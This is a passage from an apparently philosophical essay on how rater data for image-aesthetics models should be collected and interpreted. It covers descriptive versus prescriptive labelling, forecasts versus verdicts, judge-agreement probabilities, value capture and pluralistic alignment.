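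Developers face a practical version of these disputes when they instruct raters. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two aims in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), using examples such as hate speech. In descriptive labelling, developers encourage raters to give their own views, so that the data show the range of opinion. In prescriptive labelling, developers ask all raters to apply one view, set out in written guidelines.

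In descriptive data, disagreement is part of the result, so low agreement is no sign of poor quality. In prescriptive data, it means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset builders to choose one aim and state it. Developers make the mistake of mixing the two when they ask raters which picture they prefer and then remove those who disagree with a panel of artists. They are asking a descriptive question but filtering the answers by a prescriptive standard that nobody has written down.

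Which aim makes sense depends partly on whether one answer can serve everyone. One answer can serve almost everyone when the photograph shows the inside of a pocket. Goree points out that many phones record a short burst of frames when someone takes a picture, then keep the one that scores best on a few simple measures, and few people miss the frames with a thumb over the lens. But when Goree deliberately moved the phone while photographing a Kandinsky print, it selected a neighbouring frame with less blur. A rule that suits almost everyone can still fail someone who wants the opposite, and that person may never see the discarded frame.

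In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost". A phone that keeps sharp frames does well on this test, especially if its owner can switch the feature off. A single ranking of abstract and figurative paintings does badly, because it would be wrong for many people and they would gain little from sharing it.

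Prescriptive labels also need someone with the authority to write the rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, proposes that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated, rather than preferences. A newspaper's picture desk could negotiate such a standard with its photographers and readers, and they might agree that front-page photographs should be sharp, honest and easy to read at a small size. If trained raters then agree about which pictures meet the rule, their agreement shows that the rule is clear, but not whether the pictures are beautiful.

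### Forecast, summary or verdict

A learned score of 8 could be making any of three claims:

| | What it claims | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | You will probably give this picture an 8 | You look at it properly and give it a 4 |
| Summary | These raters gave it an average of 8 | A recount of their ratings |
| Verdict | This picture is better than one that scores 6 | The philosophers disagree |

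Most pictures a model scores have no ratings, so its summary is usually an estimate of what the average would have been if the same kind of people had answered the same question. A developer could check the estimate by asking them. Unlike a verdict, which is a claim about the picture, forecasts and summaries are claims about people, so more ratings can make them more accurate.

Imagine that 1,000 people have rated two pictures so often that no rating error is left. Of these, 900 have no training in art and 100 have a great deal:

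| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 untrained viewers | 7 | 5 |
| 100 trained viewers | 5 | 8 |
| Average of all 1,000 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Someone who thinks the better picture is the one people like more on average will choose A. Hume would choose B, if the trained viewers met his conditions. Kant would say that we can't tell which is better from these numbers. Kölbel would say that A is better from some perspectives and B from others. They all accept every number in the table, so more ratings would give none of them a reason to change their mind. Reaching a verdict from the ratings requires a further premise about whose liking counts and why liking has anything to do with merit.

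Even if all 1,000 people preferred A, someone could still think they were all missing something, as people sometimes conclude about their own past taste. A developer could define "better" as "has the higher average", but the score would then only summarize people's preferences, and anyone could still ask whether the higher-scoring picture was better in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Agreement as evidence of worth

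The best reply is that ratings can support a verdict without proving it. Doctors can be wrong, but when ten of them examine a patient separately and agree, we have good reason to believe them. Agreement among informed judges of art might be evidence in the same way.

Suppose that one of two pictures really is better, with even odds on which. Each judge decides independently and has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. If seven out of ten judges choose A, the probability that A is better is:

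0.6⁷ × 0.4³ / (0.6⁷ × 0.4³ + 0.4⁷ × 0.6³) ≈ 0.84

The result depends heavily on each judge's 60% chance of being right. If that chance were 50%, the probability that A is better would stay at 50% after the same votes. If it were 40%, perhaps because the judges had been trained to admire the wrong things, the probability would fall to 16%.

Two independent judges choosing between two answers agree 52% of the time if each is right 60% of the time, and also if each is right 40% of the time, so we can't tell from their votes alone which accuracy is the true one. Dawid and Skene's method resolves this by initially treating the majority's answers as correct, but for art, whether the majority is right is what we wanted to find out.

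The judges must also be independent. If ten students all repeat their teacher's opinion, their votes count as one, and the probability that they have chosen the better picture is only 60%. Bourdieu's argument is most damaging to this requirement, because art experts often share an education.

Evidence other than votes can help. A judge might point out something that others can then notice for themselves, like the leather in the wine, or might have a record of admiring unknown works that later generations came to value. An experiment could also test the effect of education by randomly assigning beginners to teachers with very different tastes, giving them a year of practice, and having them all judge pictures that no teacher had discussed. If each group preferred what its teacher would have chosen, expert agreement would mostly reflect teaching. If the groups converged, their agreement would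 seem to come from something about the pictures that people appreciate through careful attention, whoever their teacher was.

Even then, we would know only that certain pictures please people who have practised looking. We would still need Hume's premise that such people's pleasure is a sign of merit. The premise is reasonable, and anyone who thinks taste can improve already accepts something like it. But it comes from an argument about art, and a developer who relies on it should choose raters who are practised and free of prejudice, which rules out an untested crowd.

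### Whether AI should share our taste

If people's present judgments can be mistaken, a model that matches them perfectly will copy any mistakes. Helliwell (2024) argues in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* that we should not want AI to share human aesthetic values fully. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Alice Helliwell*, she says that a system that only gave people what they already liked could deprive them of work like Van Gogh's, which they would learn to value later.

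Helliwell expects some differences to arise by accident. She cites evidence that image classifiers rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. Given data showing how much we love landscapes with trees, a system might infer that we love green. She also thinks AI may already have contributed something new in the weirdness of early generated images, such as their extra fingers and misplaced features. Some artists deliberately exaggerated this weirdness. In a thesis on AI art, Vlaad (2026) similarly claims that artists can exploit a system's biases to give their work an aesthetic quality Vlaad calls misalignment.

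But work that departs from current taste isn't necessarily good. Later generations rediscovered some unpopular painters, but many more stayed unpopular. Helliwell admits that she can't say what a new aesthetic value would be like, because she can't yet imagine one. Her argument therefore supports letting generators produce some pictures that score badly, which people can ignore or come to like, but it doesn't support trusting a system's own taste over ours.

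She also sets limits. Some restaurants serve meals in the dark so that diners notice flavours more, and she imagines an AI system that permanently damages people's sight for the same purpose. The experience might be original, but we would want the system to share our moral values closely enough never to offer it.

*Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes influence in the other direction, from scores to people. Nguyen describes how someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and comes to be guided by that version instead. For example, a person starts wearing a fitness tracker to be healthier and ends up caring about step counts. Nguyen objects that such numbers can't be adjusted to fit one person's life, because they are made to suit institutions, which need measures that work for everyone.

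A score can replace the values of the people who use it. A photographer might join a contest site to take better pictures and end up taking the kind that score 7. Developers might set out to build a generator that makes beautiful images and end up discussing only its reward score. The generator itself had no values for the score to replace. Goree and colleagues worry about a similar effect on whole societies, in which choices about data collection make some differences in taste seem legitimate and others illegitimate, and the ratings then become self-fulfilling.

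People may still reasonably accept a simple measure. A beginner can learn a lot from contest scores, and a shared number lets strangers compare pictures without a long discussion. Nguyen's complaint applies when people stop asking whether the number still serves what they originally cared about. They are more likely to keep asking if the score's makers describe it as a summary of certain people's votes than if they call it "aesthetic quality".

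*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three kinds of language model that closely match the options Halpern and colleagues list for avoiding a single standard. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, a steerably pluralistic model takes on whichever perspective the user specifies, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

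Each kind of model needs a different ground truth for pictures. A steerable model has to predict what someone with a specified taste will like, and that person can say whether the prediction was right. A model that matches a population needs a summary of that population's preferences, and someone has to choose which population to use. Only the Overton model depends on something like a verdict, because somebody has to decide which pictures are reasonable answers and which are bad. This is close to Hume's problem of telling blameless differences in taste from defects, and a developer who settles it by excluding whatever few people like is again treating popularity as the standard.
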